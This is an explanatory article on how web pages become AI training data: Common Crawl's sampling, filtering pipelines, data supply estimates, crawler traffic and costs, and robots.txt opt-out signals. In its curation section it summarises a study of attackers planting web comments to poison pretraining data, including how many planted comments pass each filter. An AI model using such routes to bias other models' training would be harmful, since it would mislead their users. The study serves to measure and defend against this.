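# The race to scrape the web for AI training, and the security risks of web-crawl data

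## How web pages become training data

Web scraping for AI training is the automated copying of public web pages into the text collections that developers use to build generative AI models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn by predicting text piece by piece, and they need trillions of pieces, which the open web supplies at little cost. Because almost anyone can publish on the web, developers who use it are training their models on the work of strangers. Most of these strangers wrote for human readers without thinking of AI, though a few may have written with the models in mind. The use of strangers' writing is the source of both the disputes over ownership and the worries about security.

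The copying begins with a crawler, a program that automatically fetches web pages and follows their links to find more. The stored pages make up a web crawl. Search engines depend on crawlers, and large AI companies run their own, but many training sets start from the free archive of Common Crawl, a small American nonprofit. Outsiders can study the process best through Common Crawl because it publishes its data and much of its method.

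### Common Crawl and its archive

Gil Elbaz founded Common Crawl in 2007. He had earlier co-founded Applied Semantics, an advertising company that Google bought in 2003, and he later said he feared that Google's store of data would make it a "monopoly of innovation". *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), a study for the Mozilla Foundation, interprets Common Crawl's archive as a response to that fear, because it gives researchers and small companies the kind of data that only a search giant would otherwise have. The Elbaz family's foundation still provides most of the money. Common Crawl had three staff when Baack gathered material in 2023 and, by its own account, has about 18 in 2026.

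The staff remove very little of what the crawler collects, on principle. Someone who wants to measure hate speech in a country needs the hate speech in the sample, the director told Baack, so whoever downloads the data has to filter it. The staff make an exception for spam, partly because a crawler can get stuck following links between junk pages.

Common Crawl's archive goes back to 2008 and takes up more than 10 petabytes. The organisation counts over 300 billion pages in it and publishes a new crawl about once a month. *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that the latest crawl holds 2.20 billion pages from 34.2 million registered domains (names such as example.com). Roughly a third of the addresses, 767.9 million, had not appeared in any earlier crawl.

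Common Crawl automatically selects each month's pages from a database of candidate addresses, which held about 25 billion in August 2023. Replying to a question from Allison (2024, *URL seeds?*) on the project's mailing list, the engineer Sebastian Nagel explained that each month's pages are a stratified sample. Every registered domain is a stratum, and the domain's "harmonic centrality" rank determines how many of its pages the crawler takes.

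Harmonic centrality measures how easily one can reach a site by following links. It is the sum of 1/d over every other site on the web, where d is the number of links on the shortest path from that site. If a blog can be reached from four sites in one link and from six others in two, those ten sites add 4 + 6/2 = 7 to its score, and more distant sites add to that. Google's PageRank gives more credit for links from sites that are themselves important, which encourages spammers to build rings of pages that link to one another. Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* describes harmonic centrality as harder to game.

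Common Crawl (2026) explains that the crawler favours pages it has not fetched for some time, but returns less and less often to pages that rarely change. New addresses come from the previous crawl, from a small scouting crawl and from sitemaps, the lists that some sites publish of their own pages. The database drops any address the crawler has not come across for 13 months, according to Nagel's *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project* (2022). The crawler obeys robots.txt, a text file in which a site states which pages crawlers may fetch.

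Well-linked sites thus appear in crawl after crawl, while obscure ones appear only in some. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026), a paper by three Common Crawl researchers, measures this from the overlap between crawls. If each crawl captures a fraction c of the domains within its reach, and a fraction α of those domains survives from one round to the next, the share of one crawl that reappears t rounds later should be c × α^t. With c at 0.5 and α at 0.9, that is 45% after one round and about 30% after five. No single pair of values fitted the real crawls of 2020 to 2025. A model with a permanent core of well-linked domains, which every crawl captures, and a changing set of domains around it fitted much better. The choice of pages affects every later stage, since no filter can recover a page that the crawler never fetched.

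Common Crawl's main crawl engineer told Baack that the archive does not contain the whole web, despite frequent claims that it does, and that its share is "very, very small" judging by how many addresses exist. Behrendt (2022) asked for a rough figure in *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?*, and Henry Thompson of the University of Edinburgh answered that there can be none. Servers generate many pages on request to suit the visitor, the date or the advertisements, so the web has no finite total to divide by. Nagel added that the crawl held a few hundred thousand YouTube pages, a minute part of the site, without the videos. The small share is partly deliberate. The director told Baack that a crawl ten times as large would include more low-ranked pages, leaving users with more junk to discard.

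### The route of one page

Suppose a cook publishes a post about dried beans on a small blog, and a reader comments that beans take longer to cook in the mountains because water boils at a lower temperature there. For that comment to reach a model, the page has to pass through a curation pipeline, the sequence of steps that turns a web crawl into a training set.

Dataset builders arrange the steps in different orders. *OLMo* (2024), which describes an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, puts language filtering first and duplicate removal fourth. The steps below follow the order used for Dolma 3, the institute's newer corpus, because Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured how many pages with comments survive each of its steps. Working offline, without touching the live sites, they replaced the readers'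 comments on real pages from a December 2025 crawl with short texts of their own, then ran the pages through the published tools. They were studying attackers who plant comments, but honest comments go through the same steps.

First, the crawler requests the page and stores the server's reply, which is mostly HTML, the code that describes a web page. It usually skips photographs and cuts off anything beyond 5 mebibytes. It also saves users' comments if the server includes them in the HTML, and Graf and colleagues found that servers generally do. They detected comment systems on 3.4% of the 181,857 pages they scanned.

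Text extraction then removes code, menus and other page elements, leaving plain text. Common Crawl supplies a plain-text version, which for November 2026 takes up 6 tebibytes compressed, compared with 88 for the full pages. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research lab, found the names of menu items still in Common Crawl's version, so it extracted the text itself for its corpus, The Pile. In the test by Graf and colleagues, 71.9% of comments survived extraction. Advertisements from automated ad networks did not, because their main content never appears in the plain text.

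Next, rule-based filters, which rely mostly on counting, reject a page if its address is on a blocklist, if the text or its words are unusually long or short, if it has too many symbols relative to words, or if it repeats itself. Only 28.8% of the comment pages passed. Such rules can be crude. Baack describes one that keeps only lines ending in a punctuation mark, which would remove our reader's remark about the mountains because it doesn't end with a full stop.

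The language filter estimates the probability that a page is in English and discards the page if that probability is 0.65 or below. It also requires at least two very common English words, such as "the" or "of". Of the pages that reached this filter, 40.4% passed.

Removing duplicates made no difference to the comment pages in this test, but it can greatly shrink a corpus. *Dolma* (2024), which describes the institute's first corpus, reports three passes. Keeping one copy per web address removed 53.2% of documents, because crawls often collect the same page again. Comparing whole texts removed 14.9% of the rest. The last pass removed 18.7% of paragraphs, including text repeated under every article by the same author. These passes would leave one copy of the bean post, perhaps without the cook's short biography.

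The last step is a quality classifier, a small model that scores each page. In Dolma 3, a page stays if its score clears the threshold for its topic, and 47.1% of the remaining comment pages did. The classifier's standard of quality depends on the examples its builders chose. For The Pile, EleutherAI used the text of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted at least three times. It then chose how similar other pages had to be to those examples based on the size of the corpus it wanted.

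Multiplying the pass rates of the three filters shows that about 5.5% of the pages whose comments had survived extraction would get through. With the readers' original comments in place, the figure was 7.2%, and Graf and colleagues do not regard the difference as significant. The builders then mix the surviving pages with other sources and cut the text into tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model processes.

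None of these steps checks who wrote the text or whether it is true. The blocklist comes closest, but it checks only the page's address. The classifier gives high scores to prose that resembles its examples, so a well-written falsehood can score as high as a well-written fact. Filters also miss some of the content they do target. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) cites research that found hate speech on 2 to 6% of Common Crawl pages, and notes that such content persists after conventional filtering. Baack notes that the keyword list used to filter Google's C4 corpus also tends to remove harmless writing from gay and transgender communities.

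### The corpora, and who discloses them

Most developers in Baack's survey had not filtered Common Crawl themselves. They used a version that somebody else had filtered and published, so one builder's choices can pass into many models. These are the main ones that matter here:

| Corpus | Builder and year | Contents | Common Crawl's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | Google, 2019 | one Common Crawl snapshot after rule-based filtering | all |
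| FineWeb | Hugging Face, 2024 | 15 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots | all |
| DCLM | DataComp-LM project, 2024 | filtered web text | all |
| Dolma 3 | Allen Institute for AI, 2025 | web pages, academic PDFs, code and more; 5.9 trillion tokens in the main training mix | about 97% of the available documents |

*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) lists FineWeb's complete reliance on Common Crawl as a limitation and suggests adding books or speech transcripts. *DataComp-LM* (2024) introduced DCLM, and the shares for DCLM and Dolma 3 come from Graf and colleagues. The 97% is a share of the documents that the builders could choose from. The share of tokens in the final mix can differ, because an academic paper is far longer than a blog post.

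More than 80% of the tokens in the training dataset for GPT-3, the 2020 model from which OpenAI developed ChatGPT, came from filtered Common Crawl data. Baack found that at least 30 of 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023 had used some version of Common Crawl.

Since then the best-known developers have told the public less. OpenAI gave no information about the training data of GPT-4, and Meta gave none for Llama 2, as Baack complained in early 2024. *Olmo 3* (2025), the paper that introduced Dolma 3, compares its models with a few other "fully open" ones, such as Apertus and Marin, whose makers publish the training data along with the model, and with Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama, whose makers let anyone download the model but do not release the corpus. OpenAI and Anthropic have released no corpus from which an outsider could work out Common Crawl's share in their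 current models. PPC Land's *common crawl supplies paywalled content to ai companies despite publisher objections* relays an investigation by The Atlantic that names both companies among the archive's users, though Common Crawl has rejected several of the magazine's claims, and the dispute over paywalled articles continues. The measurements of filtering above therefore describe open pipelines, and the public cannot check whether closed ones filter more or less strictly.

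### Pretraining, post-training and retrieval

A web page can influence an AI system's answer at three points, which differ in how much human attention the text gets and how long its effect lasts.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across the whole corpus. Nearly all web-crawl text enters training at this stage, and there is too much of it for anyone to read beforehand. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person reading nonstop would need more than 30,000 years to finish the 5.9 trillion tokens of Dolma 3's main mix. *Olmo 3* describes two further rounds before the base model is ready. The first uses 100 billion tokens of selected text and exercises, and the second uses 50 or 100 billion tokens that include many long documents.

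Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant or an agent, using much smaller and more carefully chosen data. In one common method, workers write example answers to sample questions and rank the system's replies from best to worst, and the developer then trains the model towards the replies the workers preferred. People look at much of this data, but the model can still retain what it learned from the web in pretraining.

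Retrieval does not train the model. A chatbot that searches the web fetches pages while it is answering and adds their text to the model's input. If the cook corrects a mistake in the bean post tonight, a chatbot that retrieves the page tomorrow will get the corrected version, but a model trained on last year's copy will stay the same until its developer retrains or replaces it.

### What makes data untrusted

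Security engineers would call the bean post and its comments untrusted data. Here the term means content whose author nobody has authenticated and whose integrity nobody has checked. Authenticating an author means establishing that the text comes from the person or organisation named as its author. Checking integrity means confirming that the text has not changed since that author released it.

An ordinary web crawl does not verify who wrote the text on a page or whether anyone changed it before the crawl. A secure connection can show which server sent the page, but not who typed the comment at the bottom, or whether the site's owner or an intruder edited it afterwards. Common Crawl does not alter its archive files once it has written them, so they preserve what the server sent on the day of the crawl, but they do not reveal what happened to the text earlier.

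Untrusted data can be accurate and well meant. The reader who commented about cooking beans in the mountains was trying to help, and was right that water boils at a lower temperature at altitude and that beans take longer. The comment is still untrusted because anyone could have used the name above it, and nobody has compared the text with what that person originally typed. A health ministry, on the other hand, can put a valid digital signature on a leaflet that contains a misprinted dose, and the leaflet will pass both checks despite the error. A developer who refused all untrusted data would avoid some lies but lose the advice about beans and nearly everything else in Common Crawl.

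## Why AI developers collect so much of the web

Common Crawl gives its archive away, yet the large AI companies also run their own crawlers, and many site owners complain about the load. People often call this a race. The argument is roughly that more text makes a better model, but people have published only so much text, rival companies are already copying it, and site owners are closing pages that anyone can fetch today. By this reasoning, a developer gains by copying as much as possible now and deciding later what to use.

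The closing of pages is the most important of these reasons. Unlike oil, text is not used up when a company takes it. After one company copies the cook's bean post, the next can still copy it. If every page stayed open, a developer would lose very little by waiting until it needed the text.

### How much text a model needs

Developers measure a model's size by its number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind studied how to divide a fixed amount of computing between a larger model and more text. They found that developers should use about 20 training tokens per parameter, a ratio known as the Chinchilla rule. Under this rule, a model with 13 billion parameters would need about 260 billion tokens.

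Under the same rule, a developer with four times the computing power should use twice as much text. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a model with N parameters and D tokens takes C = 6 × N × D operations. The rule sets N at D/20, which gives D = √(20C/6). The computing power used for pretraining grows about fourfold a year, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), while the text on the web grows by about 3%.

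Many recent models are trained on far more text than the rule requires. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The smaller one, V4-Flash, has 284 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 32 trillion tokens, 123 times the 260 billion that the rule gives for 13 billion parameters. The rule comes from models that use every parameter for every token, so this comparison is a little unfair. For all 284 billion parameters, the rule gives 5.7 trillion tokens, and V4-Flash was still trained on more than five times that. The larger model, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters in total and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, or about 20 tokens per parameter, which is close to the rule.

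Developers go beyond the rule mostly to save money. Hoffmann's group considered only the cost of training, but a developer also pays every time somebody uses the model, and a small model costs less to run. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) explains that including this cost favours smaller models trained on more text. Meta's Llama 2 was trained on about 1.8 trillion tokens in 2023 and Llama 3 on 15.6 trillion a year later, according to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026). The number doesn't rise with every release, however, and *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion for a model from August 2026.

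It is harder to say how much of a model's improvement comes from the extra text. DeepSeek's V4-Flash beat the older V3.2 on most of the company's tests while using about a third as many parameters per token. Its training corpus was more than twice the size of V3's, which Kili Technology, a seller of training data services, puts at 14.8 trillion tokens. But DeepSeek also changed the model's design, the quality of the data and the training method, and it credits all three.

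### How much text there is

The best-known estimates of the supply of web text come from *Will we run out of data?* by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022, revised 2024). They estimated that Google's index holds 250 billion pages. At about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token, that would be some 440 trillion tokens. When they allowed for the uncertainty in each number, they got a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They put Common Crawl at 130 trillion tokens and the whole web, including social media posts that search engines cannot reach, at 3,100 trillion.

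Villalobos and colleagues estimated that developers could use only 10% to 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without making their models noticeably worse. They then adjusted upwards because developers can train on good text more than once. Their research group, Epoch AI, puts the resulting stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. DeepSeek's 33 trillion is about a ninth of the central figure.

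The 2024 projection was that the largest training sets would match the whole usable stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. It relied partly on past growth of 2.4 times a year. At that rate, the largest sets would grow from around 10 trillion tokens in 2024 to about 58 trillion by 2026. DeepSeek's training set is well below that. The American companies with the strongest models do not publish their counts, so outsiders can't tell whether the largest sets are growing as projected. If a developer at 33 trillion tokens grew at that rate, it would reach 300 trillion in about two and a half years.

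Paying people to write more would hardly help. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Private posts and messages are a larger source, but using them would seriously violate people's privacy, and they estimate it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half.

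The stock of data is finite, but the estimate of its size ranges from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. A developer who believes the higher figure has much less reason to hurry than one who believes the lower.

### Pages that close

There is good evidence that site owners are withdrawing permission. The New York Times, CNN, Reuters and the Australian Broadcasting Corporation asked OpenAI not to crawl their sites in 2023, and many other news organisations followed. *Web Data Diminishes*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the share of regularly updated sites making such requests rose from roughly 1% to 5% between 2023 and 2024.

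Since then the change has become partly automatic. *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (Rijo, 2026) reported in August that Cloudflare, which delivers and protects web pages for many sites, now sets domains that carry advertising to refuse AI training by default. A month later, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) announced controls for sites that want to appear in search results but not in training data. The operators of many crawlers can ignore these refusals, but a developer planning for the next five years has to expect fewer open pages.

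A website's refusal to be crawled today doesn't affect copies made in 2022, and those copies can become more valuable as methods improve. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes an example from the chipmaker NVIDIA, which had previously used a language model to rephrase only the best pages from Common Crawl. For the new model, NVIDIA went back to 110 crawls, the oldest from 2013, and rephrased the next quality tier down, which produced 2.1 trillion new tokens.

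*From Data to Device* (2026) tested the same idea on German pages that a filter had rated as poor educational material. A small model rewrote them in the style of textbooks or blogs. Models trained only on the rewritten pages did about as well as models trained on pages that had been better from the start, and clearly better than models trained on the poor originals.

These results support the advice to collect now and choose later, since a page that fails one year's filter may be useful under the next. They give less support to the idea of a race, because NVIDIA didn't have to keep the old pages itself. It found its 2.1 trillion tokens in an archive that any competitor can download.

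### Whether less text would do

Filters throw away most of a crawl, which suggests that quality matters more than volume. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) cites supporting work from 2025, in which repeated training on a filtered set beat training on the full set it came from, which was ten times as large. The researchers had to adjust the training settings to stop the model from fitting its examples too closely. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* notes from earlier experiments that up to about four passes over the same text are nearly as good as new text, and after that fresh text is more useful. With four passes, the 13-billion-parameter model would need only 65 billion different tokens to reach its 260 billion.

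But a developer that selects more strictly needs more text to select from. Suppose it keeps one token in ten and trains on each of those four times. A run of 32 trillion tokens then needs 8 trillion different ones, which requires a crawl of 80 trillion, more than half the text in Common Crawl on the estimate above. Developers therefore still have reason to collect everything, even though the objection is a good reason not to train on all of it.

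Better training methods might do more to reduce the need for text. Kim and colleagues at Stanford studied how best to train a model with plenty of computing power but very little text, limiting themselves to 200 million tokens. They greatly strengthened weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero and so discourages it from merely fitting its examples, and they averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimated that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the result.

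They expect a similar saving with larger amounts of text, but this is a long extrapolation because V4-Flash used 160,000 times as much text as their main experiments. Even if the full saving carried over, demand growing at 2.4 times a year would cancel it out in less than two years.

Synthetic data, text that a model generates for training, already makes up a large part of some corpora. The company Arcee trained its largest model on 17 trillion tokens from a mix of 20 trillion. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) states that Arcee's data supplier generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web text. Rephrasing produces more training text from each page, but somebody still has to fetch the page. For mathematics and programming, however, developers can generate useful exercises with little web data, because a computer can often check the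 answers.

Reinforcement learning depends on such checks. A model attempts a task, a program or another model grades the attempt, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Companies have used it to improve their models considerably without a matching increase in web text. However, *A Stargate for Data*, by willdepue, argues that developers are quickly running out of hard tasks with answers they can grade. Most of these methods also start from a model already pretrained on a very large corpus. They may slow the growth in demand for crawled text, but so far the published training reports do not show developers doing without it.

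### Who is crawling, and for what

Nearly everyone who measures AI crawling also sells something to the sites that worry about it. Cloudflare has probably the broadest view, and it sells tools for blocking crawlers and charging them. TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), from a firm that tracks which software websites use, retrieved Cloudflare's figures on 1 October 2026. They cover crawlers that identify themselves, sorted by the purpose that their operators declare:

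| Declared purpose | July–September 2025 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 40.8% | 47.6% |
| Mixed (one crawler with several uses) | 55.6% | 38.9% |
| Search | 1.3% | 8.3% |
| Fetching a page for a user | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| Undeclared | 0.5% | 1.6% |

Mixed-purpose crawlers may also gather training data, so the share that feeds training could be from 48% to 86%. The figures also depend on when they were retrieved, because Cloudflare has twice relabelled the series. TechnologyChecker first found that search made up 16.5% of requests for August 2026, and later found 8.4% for the same month.

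In the same data, Google's main crawler ranked first in the third quarter of 2026, with 23.8% of requests, followed by Meta's and Anthropic's at about 13% each and OpenAI's training crawler at 8%. Other measurements give a different order. DataDome, which sells protection against bots, recorded nearly 25 billion requests from AI agents and crawlers in that quarter, 41.5% more than in the previous one. Two Meta crawlers made almost half of them, according to Pogorelec (2026), *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*.

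*AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (Benjamin, 2026) reports figures from 51Degrees, which sells software for identifying visitors' devices. In the year to May 2026, Amazon came first with 4.1% of all visits, while Meta made 2.9% and OpenAI only 0.09%. Benjamin suggests that OpenAI may already have copied most of the open web by May 2025. That would fit the advice to collect early, but OpenAI's crawler was still among the busiest on Cloudflare's network more than a year later.

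Some of the disagreement comes from what each firm counts. 51Degrees counted visits, each of which may involve many requests, and left out Google's main crawler because it could not separate the crawler's AI uses from ordinary search. The firms also have different customers. HUMAN Security, another seller of bot protection, reported that AI-driven traffic nearly tripled in 2025. More than 95% of that traffic went to shopping, media and travel sites, according to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*. The firms agree that AI traffic is growing fast, though a company that sells bot protection has little reason to understate the growth.

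AI crawling has shifted towards retrieval on the sites of publishers who use TollBit, a company that helps them charge AI companies for access. This shift weakens the claim that companies crawl to stockpile training data. TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025) reported that retrieval had already overtaken training on these sites in early 2025. Training crawls there then fell by about 15% between the second and fourth quarters of that year, while retrieval rose by about 33%, according to TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*.

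HUMAN Security found that training crawlers made up 67.5% of AI-driven traffic, but Fortune (2026) notes that their share is shrinking. On Cloudflare's network, their share fell from 52.7% in June 2026 to a provisional 44.0% in September. The number of training crawls may still be increasing, because the total is growing fast. For publishers, retrieval may already be a larger part of the problem than training, because people ask chatbots about their articles.

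Retrieval also gives a developer a reason to stay on good terms with websites. A chatbot needs this morning's page to answer a question about this morning's news, however many old pages the developer has stored. The developer therefore needs continued access to the site. A developer that wants a single copy for training has much less reason to care what the site's owner thinks afterwards.

### Who pays for the crawling

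Sending a request takes a crawler very little computing, but the site has to find the page, sometimes build it from a database, and transmit it, and the owner pays for the computing and bandwidth. Read the Docs, which hosts documentation for many open-source software projects, was billed $5,000 for bandwidth after one AI company's crawler downloaded 73 terabytes, about three-quarters of the compressed size of Common Crawl's entire November 2026 crawl. According to *Web Data Diminishes*, Read the Docs later saved $1,500 a month by blocking AI crawlers.

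The same article describes the effect on Wikipedia, whose text has been a standard part of training sets for years. Its traffic surged in May 2025, and most of the requests turned out to come from crawlers. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, pays for extra servers to handle the crawling. It also says that models trained on Wikipedia's text reduce the number of people who visit the site, which means fewer volunteers and donations. Aggressive crawlers disrupted service at SourceHut, which hosts open-source code.

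Site owners accepted the cost of serving search crawlers because search engines sent them readers. AI companies send far fewer. In the third quarter of 2026, Google fetched 4.9 pages for each visitor it sent to a site, while OpenAI fetched 309 and Anthropic 988, according to Cloudflare data that TechnologyChecker collected. These ratios vary widely over time. Anthropic's was 5,143 in the previous quarter, and Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* put it at 38,000 in July 2025. Even OpenAI's 309 pages per visitor is a poor return for a site that depends on advertising.

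The developer keeps whatever it earns from the improved model and pays none of the site's bills. Little would change if one conscientious company stopped crawling. If Anthropic switched off its training crawler, for example, sites would receive about 13% fewer AI crawler requests, by Cloudflare's figures, and Anthropic would lose text that its competitors would still have. Every other company faces a similar choice, so they may all keep crawling even if they would prefer less crawling overall.

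This reasoning applies much less to crawling politely than to giving up the text. A single crawler ran up the bill at Read the Docs, and its operator could have avoided most of the damage by limiting how much it downloaded from one site. A developer that crawls more slowly loses some time but little text, and the site benefits even if no competitor does the same.

### Where developers share

AI developers publish training data for others to use, so much of this activity is unlike an arms race, in which countries don't normally give each other their weapons. NVIDIA has released much of its filtered and rephrased Common Crawl text, and anyone can download FineWeb or Dolma. Most developers in Baack's survey relied on ready-filtered sets like these. Sharing also reduces the load on websites. If ten developers take the bean post from Common Crawl, the cook's server has to send it only once.

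Common Crawl's shared archive contains only monthly samples of the web, so a developer who wants all of a software manual, or today's news, has to look elsewhere. DeepSeek states that it uses licensed data alongside public pages. Competition is likely to be sharpest over material the archive lacks, especially when a site's owner can close it or sell access. A company that pays for access, or that copied the pages while they were open, has text that its competitors can't get from the archive.

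## Opt-out signals: asking crawlers not to use a page for training

An opt-out signal is a statement in a standard format that a site owner uses to ask crawler operators not to use a page for certain purposes, such as AI training. The signal cannot block a crawler, so it works only if the operator's software checks for it and the operator complies, by choice or because the law requires it.

Owners may want to refuse different things. The cook who wrote the bean post might want crawlers to stop fetching the blog because they add to the bandwidth bill. Another cook might not mind the visits but object to the recipes being used to train a model. A third might accept training but dislike chatbots that look up posts and summarise them so well that nobody visits the blog.

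If a site owner asks crawlers not to fetch a page, a crawler that obeys gets no new copy for any purpose, including ordinary search. If the owner refuses only training, Sasson (2026) points out in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that a training crawler can comply and still request the page, so the owner's bandwidth bill stays the same. Neither request is a good way to stay out of AI answers, since refusing training doesn't affect retrieval and refusing all fetching gives up search as well. Google began offering a separate opt-out from its AI search features in June 2026, but Southern (2026) notes in *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out* that owners did not yet have the click data to judge what they would lose by opting out.

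### How robots.txt works

Most opt-out signals use robots.txt, a convention from 1994. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published it as a formal specification, RFC 9309, in September 2022. The file sits at the top level of a site and consists of groups of rules, each addressed to one or more crawlers. The cook's might look like this:

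```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
Allow: /drafts/beans/
```

GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, follows only the group with its own name. "Disallow: /" covers the whole blog because every path on a site begins with a slash. Crawlers that the file does not name follow the group marked with an asterisk. Both rules in that group match a page under /drafts/beans/, and the longer one applies, so these crawlers may fetch the page. They may not fetch a draft about lentils, but they may fetch everything outside the drafts folder. A crawler can keep its copy of the file for up to 24 hours, so a change may take a day to take effect.

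These rules concern fetching. *Google's Illyes* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google's Gary Illyes, who co-wrote RFC 9309, repeated in October 2026 that the standard does not cover how anyone uses the content afterwards. Site owners have worked around this by relying on companies to run separate crawlers for separate purposes. *robots.txtで「AI学習に使わないで」と伝えられる？* (AI観測ラボ, 2026), a Japanese guide for site owners, gives the example of disallowing GPTBot while allowing OAI-SearchBot, which OpenAI uses for search in ChatGPT.

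The workaround requires the owner to know every crawler's name. A training crawler launched next month will fall under the cook's asterisk group, which lets it take nearly everything. The cook could close that group too, but this would turn away every search engine the file does not name. AnswerIndex's *Six days on, blocking barely moved and llms.txt is flat* (2026), a survey of popular websites, tracks 14 AI names, three of them OpenAI's and three Anthropic's. Within six days in November 2026, foxnews.com and codepen.io each began refusing the same eight training crawlers, though their lists would not necessarily cover any others.

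### The shared signal of October 2026

On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each announced that they would honour a single robots.txt signal against AI training. Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, had defined it in a draft submitted to the IETF that day, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, and told an IETF mailing list that Anthropic had started building support. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reproduces the draft's example:

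```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The first line names a use where it would normally name a crawler, and Kelley calls such a name a policy token. A company that supports the token applies the rules to its training, whatever its crawlers are called. Older software skips the group, as it would skip rules for any crawler it doesn't recognise. Some programs match names loosely, according to Kessler (2026) in *One robots.txt line, four AI companies*, so the token starts with two underscores to make an accidental match unlikely.

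Under the token, the second line means "do not train on anything", but crawlers may still fetch pages. In an ordinary group, it would mean "do not fetch anything". The third line makes an exception for pages under /press-kit/. These pages match both rules, but the rule with the longer path takes precedence, and the third line's path has 11 characters while the second line's has one. The site therefore states a preference in favour of training on its press kit.

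Kelley borrowed a definition from an IETF working group, in which training means using a work to modify the learned parameters of a generative AI model. Pretraining or post-training on the bean post would count as training, but retrieving it to answer a question or using it to rank search results would not.

A robots.txt group that uses an asterisk to cover all crawlers never matches the token. A site that has disallowed every crawler for ten years has therefore expressed no preference about training, although a crawler that follows those rules would have no pages from the site to train on. Kelley told the mailing list that the same is true of every robots.txt file published so far. Owners have to add the new group even if they have already disallowed GPTBot and every related crawler by name.

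None of the four companies has said that it reads the token yet, and they do not all mean the same thing by it:

| Company | Start | How it will read the token |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | refuses training only; a separate setting covers AI answers |
| Google | early 2027 | also refuses some AI answers, unless the site has a rule for Google-Extended |
| OpenAI | "in the coming months" | refuses training of its foundation models; its existing crawler rules still apply |
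| Anthropic | work under way, no date | no published interpretation beyond Kelley's draft |

Sites can already use the name Google-Extended in robots.txt to control both the training of future Gemini models and "grounding", Google's word for retrieval. *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Google's John Mueller as saying that Google will treat the shared token as a refusal of Google-Extended if the site has no explicit rule for that name. A recipe site that adds the token only to avoid training may therefore disappear from answers in the Gemini app. It could add a rule allowing Google-Extended, but that would presumably permit training again, because Sasson found no way in Google's documentation to keep grounding while refusing training. Ordinary search rankings are unaffected, and a setting in Google's Search Console governs the AI features inside Google Search.

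Microsoft gives owners more choice. *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026) describes settings that let a publisher refuse training while allowing Microsoft's Copilot assistant to cite its articles, or allow grounding in Microsoft's own products but not in the service it sells to other businesses. On 1 March 2027, Microsoft will stop treating two older page tags, NoArchive and NoCache, as AI refusals. Before then, as soon as it detects one of the new preferences anywhere on a site, it will ignore the old tags on every page of that site, so an owner who converts ten pages as a trial could unintentionally remove the protection from thousands of others.

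OpenAI has not explained what happens if a site's rule for GPTBot conflicts with its rule for the token. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes the scheme as voluntary and says the company will give details when the scheme starts.

### The IETF's own drafts

The token has the support of four large companies, which makes it look more official than it is. Anyone may submit a draft to the IETF, and people submit more than 1,000 a year, according to *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026). Kelley's draft has no formal standing there and will expire in May 2027 unless somebody renews or replaces it. The IETF's AI Preferences working group has worked on the problem for nearly two years and has adopted two other drafts, which means its members roughly agree to pursue them.

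One of these defines the vocabulary of uses that an owner can allow or refuse. The December 2025 version, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2025), had two categories: training or fine-tuning a foundation model, and search. It defined search narrowly, requiring a result to link to the page's location and represent the page, if at all, only with verbatim excerpts. An AI summary of the bean post would not count as search, even if it linked to the post. *「検索はOK、学習はNG」をrobots.txtに書く草案* (日高, 2026) reported that a later version had three categories by September 2026. Cooper describes the members as close to agreement on training and search but still divided over how to define the use of pages in AI answers.

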